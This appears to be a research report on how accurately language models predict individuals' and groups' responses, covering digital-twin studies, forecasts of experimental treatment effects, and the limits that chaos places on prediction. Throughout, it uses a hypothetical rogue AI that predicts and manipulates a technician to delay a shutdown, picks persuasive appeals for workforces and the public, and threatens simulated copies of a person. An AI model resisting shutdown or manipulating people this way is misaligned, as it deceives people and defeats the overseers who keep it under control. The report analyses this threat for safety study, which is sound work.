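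The twins were more accurate for some people than for others, a distortion the paper calls representation bias. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The twins' answers also had ideological biases, expressing more trust in other people than the humans' answers did and more favourable views of technology, such as employers' use of algorithms to choose whom to hire.

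The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins got factual questions right where people made mistakes, and their answers often lacked common biases. For example, people tend to choose an option more often when a similar but clearly worse one is added, but the twins didn't show this effect. They strongly preferred the default option in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

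Hyper-rationality matters to the argument about rogue AI because Gorman and Armstrong thought an AI would do the most harm if it knew people's irrationalities, and these seem to be among the things twins reproduce worst. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same weakness in several other models. In a standard scenario that tests whether people prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, about 45% typically refuse a vaccine. Twins built on five models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

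This weakness may not last. Five of the models Zhang and Ma tested reproduced between 5 and 7 of 16 known effects, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. A model that is too rational when it simulates a person may also still have learned from psychology papers which mistakes people make. It could then exploit those mistakes without simulating the person.

### A comparison with ordinary machine learning

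The low scores could mean that the model made poor use of good data, or that the data contained little information about the answers. Peng and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving the same profiles to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost had a large advantage because, for each question, it could learn from the real answers of up to 650 other participants, but its correlation stayed below 0.29.

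The twins had no such answers to learn from, but their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, and their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75. The language model therefore found a good part of what XGBoost could find, at least about who would score higher than whom. Much of the problem seems to be that 500 answers to general questions, even questions psychologists chose carefully, don't reveal much about whether someone will share a certain article.

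### More favourable results

The best-known favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later.

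In the original 2024 results, the interview-based twins scored 85%, compared with about 70% for twins that had only demographics. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is the twins' accuracy divided by how accurately the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and her twin gets 68% of her answers right, the twin scores 85%.

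A later revision of the paper gives raw figures for twins running on Claude Opus 5.5. In these figures, an answer counts as right only if it matches exactly.

| Method of prediction | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

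In this study, adding personal data improved predictions by about 12 points over demographics alone. The best of these twins would score 92% on the scale used in 2024, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on that scale.

Twin-2K-500 had also looked promising before the mega-study. A team led by Olivier Toubia of Columbia reported that its twins were about 72% accurate on questions held back from the profile, or 88% of test-retest accuracy. The mega-study used the same people and much the same twins, and its raw accuracy was similar, at 0.748. Its results look so much worse mainly because Peng and colleagues also measured how well a model does without any personal data, which the original study had not done.

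Centaur, the model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments, succeeded at the different task of predicting a participant's next choice from the instructions and that participant's earlier choices in the same experiment. This doesn't require knowing who the participant is.

Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the older Llama model underneath Centaur, the format of their prompts and the unfamiliar questions. Oh and Gobet's far smaller models matched Centaur in familiar experiments, so some of Centaur's success may come from regularities that are easy to learn. Centaur's results are good evidence that an AI can predict choices in repeated, well-documented tasks, but weak evidence that it could predict one person's reaction to something new.

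### Why the figures don't contradict each other

These studies measure success differently. In particular, some calculate a correlation across questions and others across people. Suppose an employer asks staff to rate a pay rise, a free lunch and a fire drill from 1 to 7, and a forecaster predicts 7, 5 and 2 for everybody. The correlation across the three questions will be high for nearly every employee, because nearly everyone prefers a pay rise to a fire drill. But the forecast is the same for all of them, so it can't show which employee minds fire drills most.

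Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 interview study calculated its correlations across questions, while they calculated theirs across people. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation with twins from Twin-2K-500. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no higher than chance could produce.

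The subject of the questions also matters. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey, using three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They withheld 183 questions and gave the models up to 766 of each person's other answers. The model Qwen 3's correlation across people rose from 0.30 with demographics alone to 0.59 with all the other answers, about three times the figure in the mega-study.

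However, only 3.8% of the withheld questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about migration, housing, work, income and family. Such facts help predict each other. A person's job is a good guide to her income, and her income is a rougher guide to her home. Her opinion of a news article is less closely related to other facts about her. Personal data also helped most when the person's answer was not the usual one. It raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third.

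So an AI with a detailed file on the technician could probably fill in many missing facts about her circumstances, but it would be worse at guessing her opinion of something she has never mentioned.

### When twins carry information about the individual

A digital twin can behave plausibly without containing much information about the person it models. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing people's answers in two conditions. It tested whether the twins predicted which people would answer above or below the average for their condition, so the twins got no credit for the separate skill of predicting how people respond on average.

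The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins came fairly close to the average effect, but the correlation with individuals was 0.003. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would have predicted individuals about as well.

A general profile may have been irrelevant to these experiments, so Wang and colleagues tried a case that should have been easier, in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other side would rate them. The models were given the party each person supported. This relevant information helped only a little. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. The newer of two Qwen models did slightly worse than its predecessor.

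Text that people write for their friends is closer to what an AI would find in someone's messages. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. They then compared the models' scores with the person's own. The posts improved the predictions for some traits and some models, but not consistently.

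A low average error can hide large errors for some people. When GPT-4 estimated people's openness to experience, its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. GPT-4 tended to rate people as open, and most of these people were. Models in general did worst with people at the extremes, which matters for a rogue AI because a person who reacts unusually might be the one who ruins its plan.

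This is weak evidence about what current systems could predict from three years of someone's e-mail. The models were GPT-4 and three small open ones, all old by late 2026, and people had supplied fewer than 900 words on average. But giving the models more of a person's text didn't reliably reduce the error.

A person's past responses of the same kind seem to help prediction more than a general profile does. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young smokers, each of whom had rated ten quit-smoking messages on five-point scales. A language model acting as a smoker's "digital twin" received a profile and seven of that smoker's ratings, then predicted the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was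 rating, compared with at most 39% for models without the person's earlier ratings.

Part of this gain may come from learning something simple, such as that a smoker rates every message highly. That would be enough to predict the smoker's further ratings, but not to identify the message that works best on them.

### The ceiling set by people's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, because they misread a question, hesitate between two options or are in a different mood. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers match their own answers on a later occasion, and researchers often express it as a correlation. It limits how well anyone can predict a single answer.

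To see why, think of each answer as a stable part, which the person would bring to the question on any day, plus a passing part that is different each time. A prediction made from older data can track only the stable part. The prediction may have a passing part too, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the passing parts are unrelated to everything else, then

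observed correlation = correlation between the stable parts × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ is the reliability of the predictions and R₂ the reliability of the person's answers. The correlation between the stable parts can't be greater than 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed √(R₁ × R₂).

Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 for survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A predictor that always gave each participant's stable opinion would have a reliability (R₁) of 1, so its correlation with the answers could reach √0.76, or 0.87. If its reliability were only 0.90, the limit would be √(0.90 × 0.76), or 0.83.

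The twins with both interview and survey data reached 0.64. After correcting for inconsistency on both sides, Park and colleagues put the correlation between the stable parts at 0.74. Inconsistency thus explains some of the shortfall, but the twins were also missing part of what the participants stably thought. (These are estimates for the opinions assumed to lie behind the answers, so they tend to come out higher than plain correlations like those in the mega-study.)

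Inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain the mega-study's correlation of 0.2. A perfectly steady predictor would be limited to 0.2 only if the answers had a reliability of 0.04, which would make them almost random. With a reliability of just 0.25, it could reach 0.5.

A forecaster can also score above 100% of test-retest accuracy. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. The forecaster does better than her own earlier answer because that answer was sometimes a lapse.

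The ceiling also depends on what the predictor can see. Someone who knows only what the technician said two weeks ago can't account for her bad mood today, but an AI reading her messages this morning might detect it. Live data could therefore raise the ceiling, though none of these studies tested this.

### From survey answers to costly actions

An attacker needs to know what people do, which may differ from what they say in a survey, where nothing is at stake. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. Twins with only demographics predicted these choices with an average error of 0.27, and twins with the interview and survey had an average error of 0.29. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The interview and survey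 data had greatly improved predictions of attitudes, but they didn't improve predictions of these choices.

The games are very different from a crisis at a data centre. The sums were presumably small, the rules were artificial, and the failure may have come from the unfamiliar setting rather than the money. Average error can also hide an improvement in ranking people, as it did in the mega-study. But this is the most direct test of costly choices among the twin studies, and it does not support the idea that a model that can predict what someone thinks can also predict what she will do.

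Twins may be especially poor guides where people care about appearances. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to give that answer more often than people did. A twin of the technician might well predict that she would follow the shutdown procedure, because that is the responsible answer. Han and colleagues' twins have a similar limitation, since they predicted how helpful smokers would find a message, not whether anyone stopped smoking.

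People's statements about their own plans can still predict their actions well, as in the Dutch contest to predict births. The technician may have told a colleague what she would do if the AI asked her to delay a shutdown, and that one message could be more useful for predicting her response than the rest of her e-mail.

### Would stronger models or richer data close the gap?

Stronger models have so far improved these predictions less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with output randomness set to zero. Interview-based twins scored 85% of test-retest accuracy in 2024 and would score about 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, although the two versions of the test may not be identical. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but they still couldn't recover information missing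 from the data.

An AI can make better use of the information it already has. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improves twins' predictions without changing the model. Suppose the researchers want to predict how 500 people will rate a new film. They have each person's twin rate that film and 249 others, and fit a formula that predicts the twins' ratings of the new film from their ratings of the others. They then put the people's real ratings of the 249 films into the formula. This method raised the correlation between predicted and real ratings across people from 0.35 to 0.52. Putting the same real ratings into the twins' prompts raised it only to 0.41. The model evidently had more information about which tastes go together than it used when it played a person.

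On Twin-2K-500, the same technique improved all thirteen types of twin that Fan and colleagues tested, but the best result was 0.299. XGBoost, a quite different method, reached a similar limit with profiles of the same people, though on a different set of questions. This suggests that most of the remaining differences between those people don't show up in this kind of profile.

Further training improves predictions when many other people have already answered the same question. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, about four points below the participants' own consistency. With demographics instead of the interviews and surveys, the trained model's accuracy was only 62.2%.

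For common attitudes, rich data and training have closed most of the gap between how accurately demographics predict a person's answers and how consistently that person gives the same answers when asked again. To do as well at predicting the technician's response, an AI would need records of what many other people did when they received a similar request to delay a shutdown.

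## Predicting how groups respond on average

An AI that couldn't predict whether a particular technician would delay a shutdown might still be able to estimate how many out of a thousand technicians would, because individual differences largely cancel out in a large group.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose a company raises its prices, and each of its 100,000 customers has a 12% chance of complaining, independently of the others. An AI that knows only this probability can forecast the total number of complaints very well. The expected number is 12,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically differs from its average, is √(100,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 103. The total will almost certainly be between 11,700 and 12,300.

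But the 12% has to be right. If the AI overrates how much customers care about the price, and the true chance is 6%, its forecast will be about 6,000 complaints too high. Having more customers doesn't help, because the AI makes the same mistake about all of them. In general, suppose that predictions for individuals have a random error with standard deviation σ, plus an error b that is the same for everybody. The typical error in the average of n people is then

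√(b² + σ²/n).

If individual errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points on a 100-point scale and the error shared by everyone (b) is 5 points, the typical error is 20.6 points for one person, 5.4 for the average of 100 people and 5.0 for the average of 10,000. Beyond 100 people, nearly all of the remaining error is shared.

A shared error can come from a false belief about the population, or from something that affects everyone at once, such as a news story on the day of the price rise. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) suggests that language models make the first kind of error. Pew surveyed American adults in January 2026 and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, acting as digital twins, answer the same questions. The appendix lists 23 questions on which at least one model's simulated sample had an average error of 5 percentage points or less, and the two models succeeded on partly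 different questions. Random errors by individual twins would mostly have cancelled out in a national sample, so the differences between the models presumably reflect what each gets wrong about Americans in general.

Models can predict average responses much better than individual ones. In an experiment described in TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 wrote personality questions and estimated the average answer to each before 600 people answered them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions drawn from a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for those from an astrology textbook. The researchers cautioned that these correlations don't show that the questionnaires measure differences between individuals.

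An AI deciding what to send to a workforce needs to predict the treatment effect as well as the average response. The treatment effect is the average difference that an intervention makes to a group's behaviour. Experimenters measure it by giving a message to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves. If the AI overestimates everyone's cooperativeness by 5 points, with or without the message, the errors cancel out and it still predicts the right difference. Errors about how the message changes people's behaviour don't cancel out, because they affect only the half that received it.

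### Seventy survey experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the largest test of whether a language model can predict treatment effects in surveys. It covers 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original experimenters had all registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

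As the German newspaper taz explains in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the researchers gave GPT-4 each experiment's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants that specified age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and outlook. GPT-4 answered as these people would in each version of the experiment. The researchers used the difference between its average answers in two versions as the predicted effect, rather than asking GPT-4 for the effect directly.

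The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4's training data might have included some of these experiments, so the researchers separately analysed those not published or posted by its training cutoff. The correlation for these was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the final one, so memorised results can't explain the success.

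GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which is a demanding comparison because pooling cancels individual forecasters' errors. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had found much the same for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts combined and 0.07 for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that combining human and GPT-4 forecasts worked better than using either alone.

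GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects, which it overestimated by a factor of about two. Human forecasters made the same kind of error. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found a similar pattern when they used three models to simulate 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects but made them two to three times too large. They also tended to produce effects where people had shown none. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that, depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant in people became significant in the simulations.

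A high correlation is still useful for choosing between messages. If forecasts and effects both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.85 means that the treatment with the higher forecast is the stronger one in about 82% of random pairs. But two treatments drawn at random from 70 different experiments are often very different, whereas an AI choosing an appeal would be comparing similar ones. A megastudy is a closer test because it tries many interventions side by side on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, and the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

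### Forecasting effects in economics

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and most of the survey experiments measured what people said. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of interventions, including school phone bans and restrictions on using food benefits to buy sugary drinks. Vivalt gathered economics studies that had public plans and whose results first appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into forecasting questions, such as how much a pricing scheme would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. The forecasting models had no web access or other tools. They received the plan and the question, and gave an expected effect and a range.

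Vivalt scored each model only on papers that came out after that model's reported knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no choice where half of people choose yes.

An error this small sounds impressive, but most of the real effects were small too, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also have been close. The mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, gives a fairer comparison:

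| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 25% |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 13% |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0% |

Part of the remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, which measure the true effect imprecisely because they have a limited number of participants. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's error was 62% lower than the error from always predicting zero.

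The newer models also predicted the size of effects much more accurately than GPT-4 had. Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and the results, and for the three newest models its slope was between 0.86 and 0.90. A slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were neither too large nor too small overall, so these models exaggerated only slightly. Each model also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so an AI could use the width of its ranges to tell which plans were riskier.

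It is hard to rule out that a model had seen some of the results. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled none from the papers in the sample, but some from papers Vivalt had already excluded. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, the models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than the average effect.

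The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. Claude drew up 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 from 36 papers had a clearly matching result that Vivalt could put on a common scale. Well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A few papers with very large errors accounted for much of the total error, so an AI that relied on such forecasts would usually be close but occasionally badly wrong.

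### Realistic answers, wrong effects

A company or an AI usually wants a forecast because nobody has run the experiment. It can check whether simulated people answer ordinary questions realistically and, if they do, may also trust how they respond to a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, tested whether this trust is justified. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of eleven messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experiment measured people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how many trees, up to eight, they got planted by doing a work task.

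Three small language models answered as each participant, using a short profile. On a 100-point scale, their answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, error in the answers was only weakly correlated with error in the effects (0.10).

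When Li and Ji showed the models the real answers of six similar people, the simulated answers became more accurate, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the effect on tree planting rose from 8 points to 44.

The models did worst on action, apparently because they inferred it from attitudes. The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants. The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji told the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. The researchers also rewrote three of the interventions to push in the opposite direction. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but those on action changed in no consistent way.

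This is a serious problem for an AI trying to influence what people do. But Li and Ji tested small, already old models on a single subject. Each country had only about 80 people per condition on average, so the human effects used for comparison were noisy, which weakens any correlation. Their criticism is also mainly about assuming that a model predicts effects accurately because its answers are realistic. Ashokkumar and colleagues and Vivalt compared predicted effects with real ones, so their results don't depend on that assumption.

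### What a match with a human result is worth

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) question the direct comparisons too. Many treatments have almost no effect, so a model that ignored the treatment would often match the human result.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed the 156 effects in the *Nature* archive that the original experimenters had specifically hypothesised. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with these effects. They counted a prediction as a match if they could be reasonably confident that it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. Always predicting zero would have matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

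GPT-4's matches are informative only for effects where predicting zero fails. There were 84 such effects, and GPT-4 matched 16 of them. A simulation as noisy as GPT-4 but with no response to the treatments would have matched between one and two. GPT-4 could therefore partly predict how people would respond, but a simple count of all matches barely shows this.

The exaggerated sizes explain how a correlation of 0.81 can go with so few matches. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points and the model predicts 8. The prediction is off by 4 points, as it would be if the model had predicted no effect. A forecaster who doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation but be no more accurate about size than one who always predicted zero. GPT-4's raw predictions reduced the mean squared error by only 10% compared with always predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues shrank the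 predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%.

A newer model made the opposite error, underestimating an effect. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment on 4,003 Americans, some of whom learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Sonnet correctly predicted that this message would barely change how willing people were to speak up about the subject. But the message changed what people believed about other Americans by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's simulated participants changed by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. Sonnet did correctly predict the direction of this change and that people who had underestimated the figure most would change most.

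### Correcting the size

An AI could try to correct its forecasts, as Shao and colleagues did, by comparing earlier forecasts with real results. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, did something similar at Spotify with data from Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines on its readers. A language model's raw output recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. The gap closed after the researchers used human data to learn how the model's output related to people's responses. Asking the model the same question many times and averaging its answers removes the randomness in its output, but not an error it makes every time, like the error b in the earlier formula.

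A rogue AI could learn such corrections from published experiments, or train a model on those experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments improved their predictions for experiments outside the training data.

It is hard to know which correction to apply. GPT-4's survey forecasts needed halving, the headline forecasts needed multiplying by about two and a half, and Sonnet's forecast of changed beliefs needed multiplying by five. Hullman and colleagues argue that no number of good matches in the past can rule out a systematic error in a new setting. Persson and colleagues agree that nobody can verify a forecast for a new kind of intervention without some human results. Vivalt's models beat the simple benchmarks without correction, but the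 experiments they forecast were mostly conventional economics experiments with detailed plans.

### User bases, workforces and publics

Getting the direction right is enough for some purposes. An AI choosing among twenty draft appeals to customers needs only to know which will work best, and current models can evidently rank treatments much better than chance. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a harmful use of this ability by asking GPT-4 to identify which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective from an existing set.

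Other decisions depend on the size of the effect. Suppose the AI expects an apology to cut complaints from 12,000 to 6,000, and the company's support staff can handle 7,000. If the apology has only half the predicted effect, the company receives 9,000 complaints and the plan fails, even though the AI was right that apologising would help.

A large user base is the easiest of these groups to forecast, because its members mostly act separately and companies often have records of how they responded to earlier messages. An AI with access to the platform might need little forecasting, since it could send the apology to 1,000 customers and measure the complaint rate to within about 2 percentage points. A forecast is more valuable when the AI gets only one attempt, or when people might notice what it is doing during a trial.

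A workforce is smaller, and its members talk to each other. Shao and colleagues looked at an experiment in which groups of five people held a discussion, each knowing some facts that the others didn't. The human groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts when they had an AI facilitator. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, the facilitator added only 1.0, partly because the simulated groups mentioned 27 facts without it. When a Mistral model played the members, the facilitator reduced the number by 1.8. These tests were exploratory, but they suggest that an AI that predicts individual employees' average response to an e-mail could still misjudge what happens once they discuss it.

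Forecasting a public's reaction to an event is harder still. Most of the survey experiments compared the views of people who had been shown a text with the views of people who hadn't. News of a real event reaches almost everyone, often through friends or commentators who have already taken a side, and any error in judging its effect is likely to apply across the population. An AI might correctly predict that a power cut would make people angrier with the government and still have little idea whether 1% or 10% of them would protest.

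## How far ahead behaviour can be predicted

Most of the experiments on individuals and groups measured a response that came soon after a question or a message. A plan that takes months also depends on later events, such as what the technician's manager decides after hearing about the delay, and what the company then tells the regulator. A small error in predicting an early event can lead to a large error in predicting a later one. In some systems, called chaotic, errors grow so quickly that no intelligence could make a detailed forecast beyond a certain point.

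### A game of pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, explains chaos with a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the distance L between any two disks is at least 5 cm.

Suppose someone's estimate of the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is round, the ball hits it where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The ball bounces off as light does from a mirror, which doubles the error in its direction to 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least (2L/R) × d. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and after N bounces the error is at least

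5^N × d.

An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it. Under quantum mechanics, no one can determine the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game for more than 12 bounces.

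Better measurement helps only a little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path to within 2 cm for about three bounces. Knowing the position a million times more precisely extends that to just under twelve.

Other chaotic systems follow the same pattern. The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small uncertainty grows by a fixed factor, usually e, which is about 2.72. After a time t, an initial error has grown by a factor of e^(t / Lyapunov time). Setting the result equal to the largest error one can tolerate, and solving for t, gives the horizon of a useful forecast:

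horizon = Lyapunov time × ln(tolerable error / initial error).

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction horizon by ln(1,000), or about seven, Lyapunov times. Extending it by another seven would take another thousandfold improvement. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* calls these "logarithmic returns".

How much chaos limits prediction depends on the Lyapunov time, which measures how fast small errors grow. Detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be below 100,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), so chaos hardly limits forecasts of it over a human lifetime. Estimating the limit for people requires evidence that their behaviour is chaotic and an estimate of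 how fast the errors grow.

### Chaos in brains and societies

Jeffrey Heninger and his colleague Aysja Johnson collected evidence in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) on whether some human behaviour is unpredictable. They call the claim that all of it is unpredictable clearly false.

Single nerve cells can behave chaotically. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical activity of a squid's unusually thick nerve fibre. Depending on the conditions, the equations produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. Experiments on the fibre showed similar behaviour, though some used stimulation that would never occur in a living squid. One neuron in the spiny lobster seems to operate close to the point where a regular rhythm turns chaotic.

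Connecting neurons to each other can create chaos or remove it. In one network in the guinea pig brain, uncertainty about the neurons' state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. But some neurons that are chaotic on their own become regular when connected in a network.

Some of the clearest experiments are on the sense organs. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people fewer than nine times a second, each flash produced the same response. Above nine flashes a second, only every second response was the same, and above twelve, only every fourth. Above fifteen, the responses became chaotic, and people said the light was flickering. In rabbits, the neurons that process smell are normally chaotic but settle into a regular pattern when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

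Evidence about the whole brain is harder to interpret. Researchers record its activity with scalp electrodes that each pick up millions of neurons at once, and they disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. But epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A measurement a thousand times more precise offsets about ten doublings, so it would extend a forecast of a seizure by three to five seconds and a forecast of the guinea pig's neurons by at most a tenth of a second.

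Heninger and Johnson say less about societies, where they claim little expertise. Traffic can flow chaotically, and engineers design roads to prevent this. Financial markets may also be chaotic, but the evidence is doubtful, partly because traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether one person can change the course of history.

AI Impacts admits a large gap in this evidence. For uncertainty about atoms to affect what someone does, every level in between has to amplify it. If one level isn't chaotic, the small disturbances average out there. Plants seem to use quantum effects in photosynthesis, and birds seem to use them to sense the Earth's magnetic field, but Heninger and Johnson know of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain. They still think an unbroken chain of amplification is likely in some important part of the brain,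 in some circumstances.

The measured times also describe electrical activity in neurons, and nobody has shown that a person's decisions become unpredictable at the same rate. The research on digital twins suggests that many don't. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, which is more than a million seconds, people gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Whatever in the brain holds a person's opinions must be far more stable than the firing of individual neurons.

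### Emulating and manipulating a person

An AI might try to predict the technician by simulating her brain in enough detail that the simulation responds as she would. It could then try a thousand messages on the simulation and send her the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that chaos would prevent this, because where the brain is chaotic, even a copy as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

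Heninger and Johnson conclude that if exact emulation of a person is impossible, an AI can't choose a message by testing it on an exact copy. They also think attacks that depend on someone's precise response to an image or a text would be less likely. The same applies to an AI's threat to create and torture many copies of a person unless she obeys, because the threat works only if the copies are good enough that she can't tell whether she is one of them.

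They suggest that the best way to predict people may be with heuristics, like those people use when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. Similarly, historical averages predict the weather more than ten days ahead better than a detailed simulation does. They find it plausible that the limit on how far people can be manipulated is fairly low, and propose comparing it with the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but did not make that comparison.

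These conclusions apply to emulation, but AI systems don't currently predict people by simulating their neurons. Digital twins and the models that forecast the results of experiments both rely on patterns in what people have said and done. Chaos in the brain may be one reason their forecasts of individuals are uncertain, but it doesn't prevent them from finding those patterns.

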